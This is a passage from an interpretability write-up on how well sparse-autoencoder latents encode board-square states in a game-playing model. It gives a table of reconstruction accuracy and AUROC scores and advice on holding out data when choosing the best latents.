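| Latents | Accuracy from reconstruction | Best latent, mine against theirs | Best latent, empty against either colour |
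|---|---|---|---|
| Mine and theirs for each square | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One for each combination except two empty squares | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Empty and mine for each square | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Occupied for each square | 67% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| One latent that is always on | 33% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The sets with "mine and theirs" and "empty and mine" now have identical scores, so the choice of reference value no longer matters. Combined latents get full credit for preserving the board, but their lower AUROC shows that no single latent isolates a square value. "Occupied" latents lose credit only because they don't distinguish colour.

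Researchers should choose the best latents on one set of games and score them on another, because the best of 8,192 latents can score well by chance. For each value on each square, they should report its frequency and the precision and recall of its best latent. Scoring positions with black to move and positions with white to move, once with the labels "mine" and "theirs" and once with "black" and "white", would show which labels each latent matches.
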